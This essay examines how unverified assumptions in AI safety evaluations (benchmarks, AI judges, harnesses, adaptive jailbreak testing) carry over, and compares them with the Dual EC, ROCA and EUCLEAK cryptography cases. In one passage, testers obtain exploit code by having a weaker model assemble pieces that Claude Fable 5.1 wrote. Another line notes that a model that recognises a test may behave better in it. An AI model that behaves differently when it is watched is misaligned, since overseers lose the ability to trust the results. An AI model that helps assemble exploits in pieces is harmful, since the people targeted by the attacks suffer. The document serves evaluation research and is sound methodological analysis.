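# How unverified assumptions spread through AI safety evaluations and shared tools, and what cryptography's record teaches

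## What a safety claim rests on

AI safety evaluations test AI models for harmful behaviour, such as giving practical help with a crime or a weapon. Developers test a model before they release it and publish the results in documents called system cards. Universities, testing companies and government institutes run further tests. Evaluators usually take the questions from a published set, have another AI model mark the answers, and run everything with a program that someone else wrote.

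Cryptography, the study of methods for keeping messages secret and proving where they came from, also relies on shared parts. Engineers have copied the same numbers and code from product to product for decades, and researchers have since tested much of what they copied. AI safety has a much shorter record of this kind. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (January 2026), the US standards agency NIST described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

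### The parts behind one number

A hypothetical model report contains the sentence "the model complied with 2% of harmful requests." The evaluator sent 1,000 harmful requests and counted 20 answers as harmful help. The 2% is an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge labels the model's answer as harmful help. A judge is a model or program that classifies another model's answers as harmful or not.

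The requests probably come from a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. Some items may not belong there. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined one set of 160 "harmful" prompts and found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts on political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A model loses marks for answering such prompts properly, which makes the 2% too high. A set full of requests that developers have long trained their models to refuse makes the figure too low. The mix of topics also affects the result. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models and found that they complied most often with copyright requests, at 45.9%. An evaluator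 could change the average a lot just by adding or dropping that topic.

A safety claim also rests on the attacks used to test it. Someone who wants harmful help may use a jailbreak, a rewording or trick that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse. In a static attack, the attacker fixes the method before knowing the defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the method against that particular defence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes an adaptive test in which an attacking model gets 400 calls, is notified when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try another way. If the invented report used only static attacks, its 2% is probably too low an estimate of what a determined person can get. If it used heavy attacks, the figure is too high for the ordinary user who asks once.

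The number of tries can make a large difference. If each of the 1,000 requests has a 2% chance of success on any one try, then 50 independent tries at each would succeed on about 64% of them. If instead 20 requests always succeed and the other 980 never do, 50 tries would still give 2%. The report's single figure of 2% fits both cases. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repeated tries on Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model for which an earlier study had reported 31% success on a single try. Without using any trick, they asked each question 50 times at a high randomness setting and counted a success if any answer passed. They reached 83%, though with a different judge from the earlier study's.

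The judge's mistakes shift the rate in a way that a short formula captures. Let α be the true share of harmful answers, TPR (true positive rate) the share of truly harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate is then

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports error rates for one automated judge, which its developers measured against 600 human labels. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. At those rates, a model that never gave harmful help would still have 2.3% of its answers flagged, so a reported 2% could consist entirely of false alarms. If the judge raised no false alarms but missed the same share of harmful answers, a reported 2% would correspond to a true rate of 2.6%.

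The direction of a judge's error can't be known without checking its labels. The judge in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) labelled many refusals as compliance, which inflates the rate. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a human annotator reviewed 618 responses, most of them hard cases, and counted 494 breaches where the automated grader had counted 402. A judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the direction either. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models whose true rate is 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The reported rates average 60% for one model and 46% for the other, because the judge's balance of false positives and false negatives differs between them.

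An evaluation harness is the program that runs the test items, collects the answers and computes the score. Its author must decide how to treat answers that are empty, cut off, or written by a different model. The last case arose with Claude Fable 5, which passed some requests it would not handle to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis included the older model's answers in its scores. Another firm, Vals AI, published two sets of scores, one with those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. These were tests of ability, but a safety test involves the same choices. A harness that records crashed or cut-off answers as refusals makes the 2% too low. One that passes meaningless output to the judge can make it too high. Chouldechova and colleagues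 mention a study whose judge flagged responses containing only placeholder marks, until the researchers filtered them out. Both faults are silent failures, meaning that the reported result still looks normal.

"The model" in the invented sentence also needs a version and settings. Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 with and without a system prompt, the instructions a product places before every conversation. Without one, 94.67% of its responses to harmful requests were harmless; with the system prompt from the company's consumer site, 99.53% were. In the terms of the invented sentence, the same model complied with either 5.3% or 0.5% of harmful requests, under marking that Anthropic made strict on purpose. Randomness adds a smaller uncertainty, because models choose their words partly by chance, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. Across 20 combinations of temperature and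 random starting number, Larsen found that the verdict changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. A single run can therefore overstate or understate a model's safety, though Larsen tested small models and the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

The last step is applying the test results to real use. Many products have a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs. Anthropic ran the tests above without its additional production safeguards, so its figures probably overstate the harm that gets through in the finished product. Some developers also use a training-data filter, which removes documents on chosen topics before they train the model. A safety argument that relies on such a filter also assumes that the filter caught those documents.

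Other differences can make a model look safer in a test than it is in use. Users bring topics, languages and long conversations that the test did not cover, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it. On September 9, 2026, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Researchers discuss this last step as a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is named for. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, borrows the idea from psychological testing, where nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. Chouldechova and colleagues illustrate a lack of construct validity with a deliberately silly example, in which an evaluator defines bad behaviour as any answer containing the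 word "hibiscus", measures it without error, and learns nothing about safety.

### Inherited assumptions

An inherited assumption is a claim that a piece of work takes from earlier work and relies on without testing. The invented report relies on the claim that its judge is accurate. If its author took the judge from an earlier paper and never compared the judge's verdicts with a person's, that claim is an inherited assumption.

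An author can also state an assumption and test it. *AI Security Leaderboard* does this by checking its judge against 600 human labels. Its results still depend on the judge as much as anyone's do, but the Leaderboard's developers know roughly how far the judge errs. That estimate does not necessarily hold for other models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, a mistake they rarely made with other models. A group that borrows a well-tested judge and uses it on a new model therefore inherits an untested assumption, at least until it checks some of the new answers by hand.

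A known limitation is a gap that the author names and leaves open. For example, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes refusal testing and the interpretation of results from the scope of its best-practice document for automated evaluations, so a reader can see the gap and look elsewhere. An inherited assumption, by contrast, often comes with no such notice. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) says that everyone who relies on published attack success rates, from defence designers to policymakers, "inherits the judge's blind spots without knowing it".

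Deliberate deception requires someone who knows that the claim is false. The same paper raises the possibility that an author who hopes for a strong result could deliberately change the score by exploiting what the judge reacts to. An unverified assumption can also be inherited when everyone in the chain is careful and honest about their own work. Outsiders can struggle to tell deception from inheritance, as they did with Dual EC, a standardised cryptographic method whose unexplained constants many experts came to suspect. Testing the part itself is useful in both cases, because the result does not depend on anyone's motives.

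### How a claim loses its conditions

Suppose a paper reports that a model resisted four named attacks in one test. A second paper cites it as showing that the model resists known attacks, and a third calls the model robust. The claim has become broader, though nobody has lied or run a new test. A reader of the third paper would expect the model to resist a fifth attack, but the first paper gave no reason to believe that.

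The best measurements of this process come from outside AI. Greenberg's *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009) mapped 242 medical papers on one belief about a muscle disease to see how citation alone had built up the belief's authority. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (Puy, Linga and colleagues, 2025) applied the same approach to two familiar claims, that irrigation produces 40% of the world's crops and that it takes 70% of the world's fresh water. The study collected 3,693 documents and followed the citations back. Between 60% and 80% of the citation paths ended in a document that had no supporting data or did not contain the number. Puy and colleagues call this growth of a claim without evidence "amplification". They also found what they call "transmutation", in which a source's "40–45%" becomes "40%" in the paper citing it. About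 9% of paths made a hedged claim firmer in this way, and about 8% did the reverse. Other citations changed the meaning, turning a share of calories into a share of food.

AI research has its own examples, and some of them understate what models can do. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, followed the citations of a 2017 experiment in which added sentences fooled the reading-comprehension systems of the day. By 2019 newer systems had halved the error rates on that test. Yet a 2020 paper still cited the experiment, which had tested older systems, as evidence about "current deep learning systems". Using AI models to summarise research may speed up this kind of overgeneralisation. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 AI-written summaries with the original texts. In a direct comparison with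 human-written summaries, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times higher in the AI-written ones. The ten models they tested are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

A safety claim can be separated from its conditions even when both appear on the same page. OpenAI begins one item in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra by stating that the model is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The next sentence gives the basis, a comparison with one earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenging requests from real use and from testers. The first sentence is easier to quote, so readers may repeat the claim without the comparison.

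Anthropic reports one result along with most of its conditions. Contracted testers spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get Claude Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on publicly known software flaws. They got no working attack from that model alone, but in four sessions they got one with the help of a second, weaker model, mostly by having it assemble harmless-looking pieces that Fable 5.1 had written. The summary "testers could not break it" would omit the time limit, the kind of task and, most important to a defender, the second model.

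### Why engineers share parts anyway

Cryptographers still recommend sharing, and a key exchange shows why. A key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret number over a line that anyone can listen to. In the common Diffie–Hellman method, both computers start from the same public numbers, such as the prime 23 and the base 5. One picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The other does the same with 15 and sends 19. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by 23 again, and both get the remainder 2, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but with a well-chosen prime of several hundred digits, she would have no practical way to work out the secret.

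The 23 and the 5 are parameters, fixed public numbers that a cryptographic method needs and that many users share. The 6 and the 15 come from a random number generator, a program or device whose output outsiders should be unable to predict. If outsiders can predict it, they can work out the secret, even though the messages look the same. Most programmers get all of this from a library, which is ready-made code that other programs or devices can use.

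The two ends of a connection must use the same parameters to agree on a key. Choosing a good prime takes expertise, and homemade code rarely gets the outside scrutiny that a popular library does. When someone finds a fault in the library, one repair can work for everyone who installs it. Customers also share the checking through certificates, in which an evaluation scheme formally states that a product met specified security requirements within a specified scope. AI evaluators have similar reasons to share, since two laboratories that use different prompts and different judges cannot compare their results.

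How much harm sharing a component can do depends on its reach, the number of other products or studies that depend on it, directly or through others. Millions of servers used the same few primes for key exchange, and their engineers believed this was safe as long as every connection used fresh messages. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) tested that belief in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. The first stage of the best available attack depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do that work once and then break individual connections quickly. They estimated that a government could afford this work for a 1,024-bit prime, and that doing it for the most common one would allow eavesdropping on 18% of the million most popular secure websites. They advised server operators to move to a prime twice as long.

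That belief failed when someone tested it. Others have surely held, but researchers have more reason to write up a part that broke than one that passed, so a collection of well-known failures is weak evidence of the risk in any given part. Estimating that risk requires evidence of how often inherited claims fail when someone tests them.

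## Case reports from cryptography: an unexplained constant and two certified libraries

Cryptographers have documented a few failed assumptions thoroughly enough for a reader to trace each one from the design decision to the discovery. The three cases below concern a random number generator with an unexplained constant, a method for generating prime numbers, and an arithmetic operation inside a security chip. In each case, the products worked normally for years, and customers had reason to think someone qualified had checked the component.

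### Dual EC in Juniper's firewalls

The US National Security Agency (NSA) designed Dual EC, a random number generator that NIST published as a standard in 2006. Like other software generators, it holds a secret number, the state, and expands it into a long stream of output that should look random. Anyone who learns the state can compute all the output that follows.

Dual EC calculates with points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of numbers (x, y) that satisfy a fixed equation. A special rule for adding two points gives another point on the curve, and multiplying a point by 5 means adding five copies of it. A computer can quickly multiply a point P by a huge number n, but nobody has published a practical way to recover n from P and nP on a well-chosen curve.

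The standard fixes two points, P and Q. Write x(…) for the first coordinate of a point. A generator in state s then takes two steps:

1. It outputs x(sQ), leaving off the first 2 of its 32 bytes.
2. It replaces s with x(sP).

Now suppose that someone knows a number e for which P = eQ. If she learns the point sQ, she can multiply it by e:

e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP.

The first coordinate of sP is the generator's next state, so she can compute all later output. In practice she sees only 30 of the 32 bytes of x(sQ), which leaves 65,536 candidates for the full value. About half of these match no point on the curve, and she can test the rest against the next few bytes of output.

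The trick also works with the small numbers from the earlier key exchange, using powers instead of multiplied points. If the prime is again 23, Q is 5 and e is 3, then P is the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. In state 15, the generator outputs the remainder of 5¹⁵, which is 19, and its next state is the remainder of 10¹⁵, which is 5. An observer who knows e and sees the 19 can compute the remainder of 19³, which is also 5. She now has the state and can predict the next output, 20. Anyone could find e by trial and error with numbers this small, but on the real curve that search is infeasible.

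Shumow and Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, presented this attack at a conference in August 2007. In *On the Possibility of a Back Door*, they pointed out that a suitable e must exist because the number of points on NIST's curves is prime. The standard did not explain where Q came from. Whoever produced Q would know e if they had chosen e first and calculated Q from it, but not if they had picked Q at random. Shumow and Ferguson did not show that anyone knew e. Others had noticed the problem earlier. According to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, John Kelsey, a co-author of the NIST standard, later wrote that someone had first raised it in a meeting of X9, a US standards committee.

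Everyone who used Dual EC with the standard's constants therefore assumed that nobody knew e. This was easier to believe because NIST, the American standards body ANSI and the international body ISO had all included the generator in their standards. However, *Dual EC* (2015) describes NSA control over NIST and ANSI, and ANSI control over ISO. If this history is right, the three standards were not separate checks. Some experts warned the public. In *The Strange Story of Dual_EC_DRBG*, Schneier (2007) called the generator too slow for anyone to use willingly and advised readers not to use it "under any circumstances".

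Eleven months later, in October 2008, the network equipment company Juniper released ScreenOS 6.2, which used it. ScreenOS was the operating system of Juniper's NetScreen firewalls, which also ran virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that let a company's offices and staff communicate over the internet. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened by taking apart dozens of ScreenOS versions. Juniper had kept the standard's P but replaced Q with a point of its own, and as of 2018 it had not explained how it made that point.

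In September 2013 the *New York Times*, working from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had engineered Dual EC to be open to attack, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. Juniper then published a statement, five years after the release, assuring customers that ScreenOS used the generator "in a way that should not be vulnerable". Its reasons were that ScreenOS used Juniper's own point and passed the output of Dual EC through a second generator, ANSI X9.31, before using it.

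The first reason holds only if nobody knows e for Juniper's point, and Juniper offered no evidence of that. The second would have been enough on its own, because the attack needs raw Dual EC output and X9.31 would have scrambled it. Several checks seemed to support the design. Juniper used an algorithm that NIST had approved, tested its output against known values, and followed common engineering advice by adding a second generator. An accredited laboratory had also evaluated ScreenOS under the US government's FIPS standards for cryptographic products, with X9.31 listed as its generator.

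But in the default configuration, X9.31 never ran. Juniper's routine was supposed to fill a 32-byte block of memory, 8 bytes at a time, by calling X9.31 in a loop for as long as a counter stood at 31 or less. Before the loop, the routine called code that fetched fresh starting values from Dual EC. That code used the same counter and left it at 32, so the loop ended before its first step. It also stored the Dual EC output temporarily in the same block of memory. The rest of ScreenOS then read the block and got 32 bytes straight from Dual EC instead of X9.31 output.

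The failure was silent because the bytes looked as random as before. Juniper's known-answer tests could not have caught it, since such a test only runs a generator on a fixed input and compares the result with a stored one. It can confirm that the Dual EC code follows the formula, but not whether anybody knows e or whether a second generator runs afterwards. The accredited laboratory also missed the fault. Checkoway and colleagues say that several experienced researchers who already suspected a bug in this routine failed to spot it until Willem Pinckaers noticed the shared counter.

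In version 6.1, the counter belonged to the routine alone, and X9.31 took its starting values from unpredictable events in the device once every 10,000 calls. Version 6.2 introduced Dual EC, the shared counter and the fetch on every call. It also lengthened the nonce, a random number that each side of a new VPN connection sends openly to help make the connection's keys unique, from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes of a single Dual EC output to recover the state, so the old nonces would have been too short. The first 30 bytes of the new nonces came from one output, which is the best possible case for an attacker. Checkoway and colleagues know of no cryptographic benefit in nonces longer than 20 bytes.

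In the last change, version 6.2 began to prepare nonces in advance and gave them priority over the device's secret numbers for the key exchange. The order matters because someone who recovers the state from a nonce can run the generator forwards but not backwards, so she can predict a secret number only if the device made it after the nonce. With the new order, an attacker could often decrypt a connection after recording only that connection. Checkoway and colleagues confirmed this on a Juniper device they had bought. They installed a Q for which they knew the secret number, set up three kinds of VPN connection, and decrypted each from its own recorded traffic. Some configurations would have resisted the attack, such as an older version of the protocol protected by a strong shared password.

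In 2012 intruders broke into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with another point. They also replaced the stored result in the known-answer test so that the test would still pass. They needed no other change to the generator, because the code from 2008 already exposed its output. Nobody without the secret number could distinguish the new output from the old, so no test of the output could have revealed the swap. Juniper shipped the intruders' Q in official releases from about August 2012 until December 2015. It was shipping that Q when it told customers, in its 2013 statement, that the devices used points Juniper had generated itself.

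On December 17, 2015, Juniper announced that it had found "unauthorized code" during an internal code review. It warned in its security bulletin, quoted by Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, that nobody could detect whether an attacker had used the fault to decrypt VPN traffic. Juniper gave few other details, so outside researchers compared the repaired software with the version it replaced, as the blog post *Juniper* (2015) describes. They found that one long number had changed, and that the numbers just before it were published constants of a standard elliptic curve. Ralf-Philipp Weinmann then found an error message in the code that mentioned an "EC PRNG", an elliptic-curve random number generator, which pointed to Dual EC. Juniper's first repair only restored its own Q. The company agreed to remove Dual EC only after the press had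 covered the researchers' results.

It is mathematically certain that for any Q there is an e, and that whoever knows e can recover the state from a single output. The experiment on the purchased device confirmed that ScreenOS exposed those outputs. The evidence about what people knew or intended is weaker. The intruders almost certainly knew e for their own Q, since they had little other reason to install it, but Checkoway and colleagues still treat this as an assumption. The case against the NSA rests on leaked documents and the unexplained origin of the standard's Q. There is no direct evidence that anybody knew e for Juniper's Q.

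The 2008 changes are the hardest to interpret. As far as Checkoway and colleagues could tell, Juniper's own engineers made them. Five changes in one release all helped the same attack, which looks suspicious, but the code alone doesn't show why someone made them, though Juniper's internal records might. By 2018 the company had not explained the changes, despite public questions to its chief security officer and a congressional hearing.

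### ROCA: prime numbers with a pattern

RSA is a widely used method for encryption and digital signatures. The owner of an RSA key picks two large secret primes, p and q, and publishes their product, N. Other people use N to send her encrypted messages or to check her signatures. Anyone who can work out p and q from N can read those messages and sign in her name. When N is 2,048 bits long and the primes are random, no known method can find them in practice on existing computers.

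Finding large primes is slow on a chip as small as the one in a bank card. The usual method is to pick random numbers and test each one until one is prime. The German manufacturer Infineon sold its security chips with an optional software library that contained a faster method called Fast Prime. Makers of identity cards, laptops and login devices used the library, and all of them assumed that outsiders could not predict its primes.

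They had official reasons to think so. According to Infineon's *Background Information on software update of RSA key generation function*, the ideas behind Fast Prime dated from 2000, and the company began to use it about ten years later, after "thorough reviews". Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certified the library and found no mathematical weakness. Devices containing it held certificates under FIPS 140-2, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, and Common Criteria, an international scheme in which an independent laboratory evaluates a product and a government body certifies it. The devices had reached Common Criteria level EAL5+, on a scale from 1 to 7.

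In 2017 a group of mostly Czech and Slovak researchers showed that every prime from the library had the same hidden form. As Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, describe it, each prime was

p = k × M + (65537ᵃ mod M).

Here M is a known number, the product of all the primes up to some limit (701 for 2,048-bit keys), and "mod M" means the remainder after division by M. Only k and a varied from one prime to the next. The form was probably meant to save time, because a number built this way is never divisible by any of the small primes in M, so fewer candidates fail the primality test. But it also makes the primes much less random. For a 512-bit key, the library chose each 256-bit prime with only 99 bits of randomness.

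The pattern is visible in the public number N. Dividing 65,537 by 11 leaves a remainder of 10, so dividing any power of 65,537 by 11 leaves either 1 or 10. Both primes therefore leave 1 or 10, and so does their product, N. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, note that an ordinary RSA key can leave any of ten remainders when divided by 11. When divided by 37, an Infineon key leaves 1, 10 or 26, while an ordinary key can leave any of 36 remainders.

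An ordinary test would not check those remainders. The numbers were prime and had the right length, messages encrypted with a key decrypted correctly, and signatures passed verification. A test of the chip's random number generator would also have found nothing wrong, because the generator was sound and the fault was in how the library used its output. To see the pattern, someone had to collect many keys and compare their remainders, or already know which remainders to look for.

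The researchers based their attack on a method that the mathematician Don Coppersmith published in 1996, which quickly finds a prime factor of N once an attacker knows about half of the prime's bits. With an Infineon key, an attacker who guesses a correctly learns the remainder of p after division by M, which is more than half of the information in p. But a 2,048-bit key has about 2²⁵⁵ possible values of a, too many to try. Nemec and colleagues realised that they knew more about p than Coppersmith's method required, so they replaced the 971-bit M with one of its divisors, which has 552 bits. This is still more than the 512 bits the method needs, and the remainders of the powers of 65,537 repeat much sooner with the smaller divisor. That left about 21 billion guesses, each taking a fifth of a second.

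The table gives the longest time that Nemec and colleagues estimated for one processor core. The attack takes half as long on average, and an attacker can divide the work among as many machines as she can rent. The costs are at the prices of the time and come from *ROCA* (2017), a web page by CRoCS, the research laboratory that led the work.

| Key length | Longest time on one core | Cost of rented computers |
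|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 |
| 1,024 bits | 97.1 days | $40–80 |
| 2,048 bits | 140.8 years | $20,000–40,000 |
| 3,072 bits | 2.84 × 10²⁵ years | not practical |
| 4,096 bits | 1.28 billion years | not practical |

Longer RSA keys are normally safer, but this library's 4,096-bit keys are weaker than its 3,072-bit keys. The library switched to a larger M for the longest keys, which revealed more about each prime. A customer who chose the longest key for safety would have made a slightly worse choice, though neither length was breakable in practice.

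The team confirmed the method by breaking randomly selected keys of 512 and 1,024 bits. For 2,048 bits, they used keys whose primes they already knew, so they could check the attack without using decades of computer time. Some affected parties still argued that the cost made large-scale abuse impossible. Estonia, which had issued about 750,000 identity cards with vulnerable keys, initially ruled out large-scale vote fraud for this reason, apparently relying on an estimate of €80,000 per card. Bernstein and Lange argued that the true cost was thousands of times lower. Estonia began to block the keys on November 3, 2017.

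Nobody outside the certification process knows exactly why it missed the pattern. Nemec and colleagues say that Infineon submitted the library only in compiled form, without the source code. They also criticise the scheme for awarding extra points to products whose designs are hard for attackers to obtain. The same secrecy kept out academics who might have recognised the problem. A similar method, published by Joye and Paillier in 2006, starts each prime from a fresh random number where Infineon used a constant, and it does not have this weakness. Bernstein and Lange asked whether BSI had never requested a justification for Fast Prime or had accepted a faulty one. In either case, the certificate would have covered a claim that nobody had properly examined.

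The researchers found the flaw by analysing keys, without opening a chip or seeing any code. For a study published in August 2016, some of them had generated large numbers of keys on smartcards from several manufacturers and compared the statistics, and Infineon's keys stood out. They had worked out why by the end of January 2017 and told Infineon at the beginning of February. In October they released a tool that recognises a vulnerable key within microseconds. In their tests it flagged all of 3 million vulnerable keys and none of 1 million keys from OpenSSL, a popular open library. They estimated that at least tens of millions of devices were affected.

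The researchers who found the flaw had planned to withhold the details of the attack for another two weeks, and Bernstein and Lange wanted to see how much protection the delay gave. Starting from the detection tool and the title of the unpublished paper, they had the main ideas within a day and a working attack within a week. Their final version ran 5–25% faster than the original. Bernstein and Lange suspect that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier. This is a guess, but the 2016 study had already published the skewed statistics, so an attacker would not have needed access to Infineon's secrets.

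Bernstein and Lange remark that a saboteur could choose a bad constant and later claim not to have known it was bad. Nemec and colleagues describe the weakness as an accidental result of making the chip faster, and nothing published about the case contradicts them.

### EUCLEAK: a calculation that took a telling amount of time

In 2017, CRoCS gave owners of affected chips several options, including switching from RSA to elliptic-curve cryptography. The team had found no fault in how Infineon's library made elliptic-curve keys. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) later described a fault in how Infineon's chips used such keys to sign. The earlier advice was still reasonable, because an attacker could exploit ROCA from anywhere with only a public key, while Roche's attack requires physical access to the device.

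The fault affects a signature method called ECDSA. To sign a message, a chip turns it into a number h and picks a fresh secret number k. From k it calculates a public number r. It then uses its permanent private key, d, to compute

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n,

where n is a fixed public number and k⁻¹ is the inverse of k, the number that leaves 1 when multiplied by k and divided by n. The signature consists of r and s. An outsider can know everything in the formula except k and d. If she learns k for a single signature, she can solve for the private key:

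d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod n.

So the chip must not reveal k while it calculates the inverse. Infineon's code used the extended Euclidean algorithm, a chain of divisions in which each remainder becomes the next divisor. The length of the chain depends on the numbers. Inverting 11 with respect to 23 takes two divisions, and inverting 5 takes four. Someone who can time the individual steps therefore learns something about the number being inverted. As a defence, the code first multiplied k by a random number, but that number was short enough for an attacker to try all its values. Infineon's repair makes the random number as long as k.

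Customers assumed that a chip certified to resist physical attacks would not leak its key through timing, and many experts had apparently checked. Roche counted about 80 Common Criteria evaluations of chips with the vulnerable code between 2010 and 2024, and almost 30 smaller reviews to keep certificates valid. The scheme grades the search for vulnerabilities from 1 to 5. Most of these evaluations were at level 5, and those of trusted platform modules, the chips that protect a computer's start-up, were at level 4.

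One certificate covered the flawed libraries in both this case and the previous one. Roche first demonstrated his attack on a card containing an Infineon chip called M7892 B11, with version 1.02.013 of the elliptic-curve library. A 2015 certification report, which Nemec and colleagues cite, covers that chip, that version of the library, and version 1.02.013 of the RSA library, which has the ROCA flaw. According to Roche, the chip was last certified with the same elliptic-curve library in 2020, three years after ROCA became public.

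There was less independent checking than the number 80 suggests, because the evaluations covered successive chips from one manufacturer with related versions of one library. The number also does not show how closely each laboratory examined the inversion. Lack of access to source code is an unlikely explanation, since Roche says that the laboratories see it during an evaluation. This seems to conflict with what Nemec and colleagues say about the RSA library, though the two accounts may describe different parts of the process.

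The evaluators may have missed the flaw because they assumed the ordinary Euclidean algorithm was safe. Other researchers had published attacks on a variant, the binary Euclidean algorithm, but to Roche's knowledge nobody had attacked the ordinary one. He quotes a 2020 paper in which Aldaya, García and Brumley observed that another library used the ordinary algorithm as a protected alternative. They called its resistance an open problem, but added that in the absence of a published attack it was "considered safe in this context". If the evaluators reasoned the same way, they adopted an assumption that no one had tested. Whether they did is unknown, because the laboratories have not explained the miss.

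Roche, who works at the French security company NinjaLab, exposed the leak through slow work on the YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. He could not check his guesses on a YubiKey because it doesn't reveal its private keys. Instead, he bought a programmable card with a similar Infineon chip, loaded keys he had chosen, and held a probe over the chip to record its electromagnetic signals. His first attempts, on a different part of the calculation, failed. Then he noticed that the time the inversion took varied.

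That was at the beginning of 2022, and Roche still had to turn the variable running time into an attack. He paused the project, tried a new method in spring 2023 without success, and gave up that summer. He started again early in 2024. The attack worked on the card in March and on a YubiKey in April, and he told Infineon two weeks later. The card could also verify signatures, which made the algorithm easier to study, because verification involves no secrets and developers may leave out some of the protections there. An evaluator with a deadline and no working attack might well have decided that the same uneven timing was harmless.

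To carry out the attack, a thief must get hold of the device, open its case and record signals for a few minutes. Roche estimates that the basic equipment costs about €10,000. He also used a better oscilloscope, which added some €30,000, but he thinks it was unnecessary. Analysing the recordings took him about 24 hours, and he expects that better software could do it in less than one. The thief must make a new recording for every secret she wants from the device, and on many websites she would also need the owner's password. To return the device unnoticed, she must also repair the case, which Roche did not study. He advises people to keep using their YubiKeys because fake login pages are a much greater danger.

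The number of vulnerable products is uncertain. Roche extracted keys from two, the programmable card and a YubiKey 5Ci. He saw strong signs of the same leak in two newer Infineon chips, and suspects that every Infineon security chip with the company's own library has it. Infineon neither confirmed nor denied this, but by July 2024 it had a working fix. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had already switched to its own library in May. Owners of older YubiKeys can't install it because the software on those devices can't be changed.

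### From cases to rates

These cases show that an inherited assumption can fail inside a product that works normally and holds a valid certificate, and they suggest which checks are likely to miss such a failure. Juniper's tests compared the generator with its formula, and ordinary use of an Infineon key confirmed only that messages decrypted. Both results were correct, but neither showed whether an outsider could predict the secret numbers. A test of an AI judge could miss a failure in the same way if it confirmed only that the judge always returns a well-formed verdict.

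The cases can't be used to estimate how often this happens. Two of the three involve the same manufacturer, and even the same certificate, so they are not independent. EUCLEAK also illustrates the bias towards published failures mentioned earlier. If Roche had not reopened his project in 2024, there would have been no report, and Infineon's library, after 14 years of expert scrutiny, would still have the same record as a library with no flaw. The 14 years also can't be treated as a typical lifetime for a hidden fault, because faults that nobody has found yet have no end date to count.

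Nemec and colleagues did report that their test for ROCA found nothing unusual in cards from five other manufacturers. But the test recognises only one pattern, and they warn that a small change to the method would hide a similar weakness from it. A better estimate would need a list of shared parts, drawn up before anyone knew which were faulty, and a record of every test on them, including those that found nothing.

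## Counting what depends on a shared component

Researchers can draw up part of such a list by counting the products that use each component, whether or not anyone has found a fault in it. The count shows how far a fault could spread, but usually not whether there is one. An exception is a set of prime numbers that was safe when only a few people used it but became unsafe once millions did.

### One computation, many victims

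Servers shared these primes for Diffie–Hellman key exchange, where most of an attacker's work depends only on the prime. The earlier example with the prime 23 and the base 5 shows why. An eavesdropper can work out in advance that 5² leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 23, and that 5¹⁶ leaves 3. If she later intercepts the number 8, which is 2 × 2 × 2, she adds 2 + 2 + 2 to get the sender's secret number, 6. If she intercepts 18, which is 2 × 3 × 3, she adds 2 + 16 + 16 to get 34, then subtracts 22 because the remainders repeat every 22 powers. That secret is 12. She can reuse these results for every key exchange that uses 23 and 5, but has to start again for another prime.

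The best known attack on large primes, the number field sieve, works in a similar way. Its first three stages build a reusable database of exponents for many small numbers. The last stage, called descent, breaks an intercepted number into pieces in the database. In 2015 Adrian and colleagues ran the whole attack on two 512-bit primes. Building the database took a week for each prime, with 2,000 to 3,000 processor cores working on part of the job. They could then break a key exchange in about 70 seconds.

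If S is the cost of the database, d the cost of one descent and n the number of key exchanges that the attacker wants to break, her average cost for each is

S/n + d.

For a 1,024-bit prime, Adrian and colleagues estimated in 2019 that S was about 6 million core-years and d about 30 core-days, where a core-year is the work of one processor core in a year. An attacker with a single target would need the full 6 million core-years. With a million targets, the work per target would fall to about 6 core-years plus the 30 core-days. At 73 million targets, each target's share of S would equal d.

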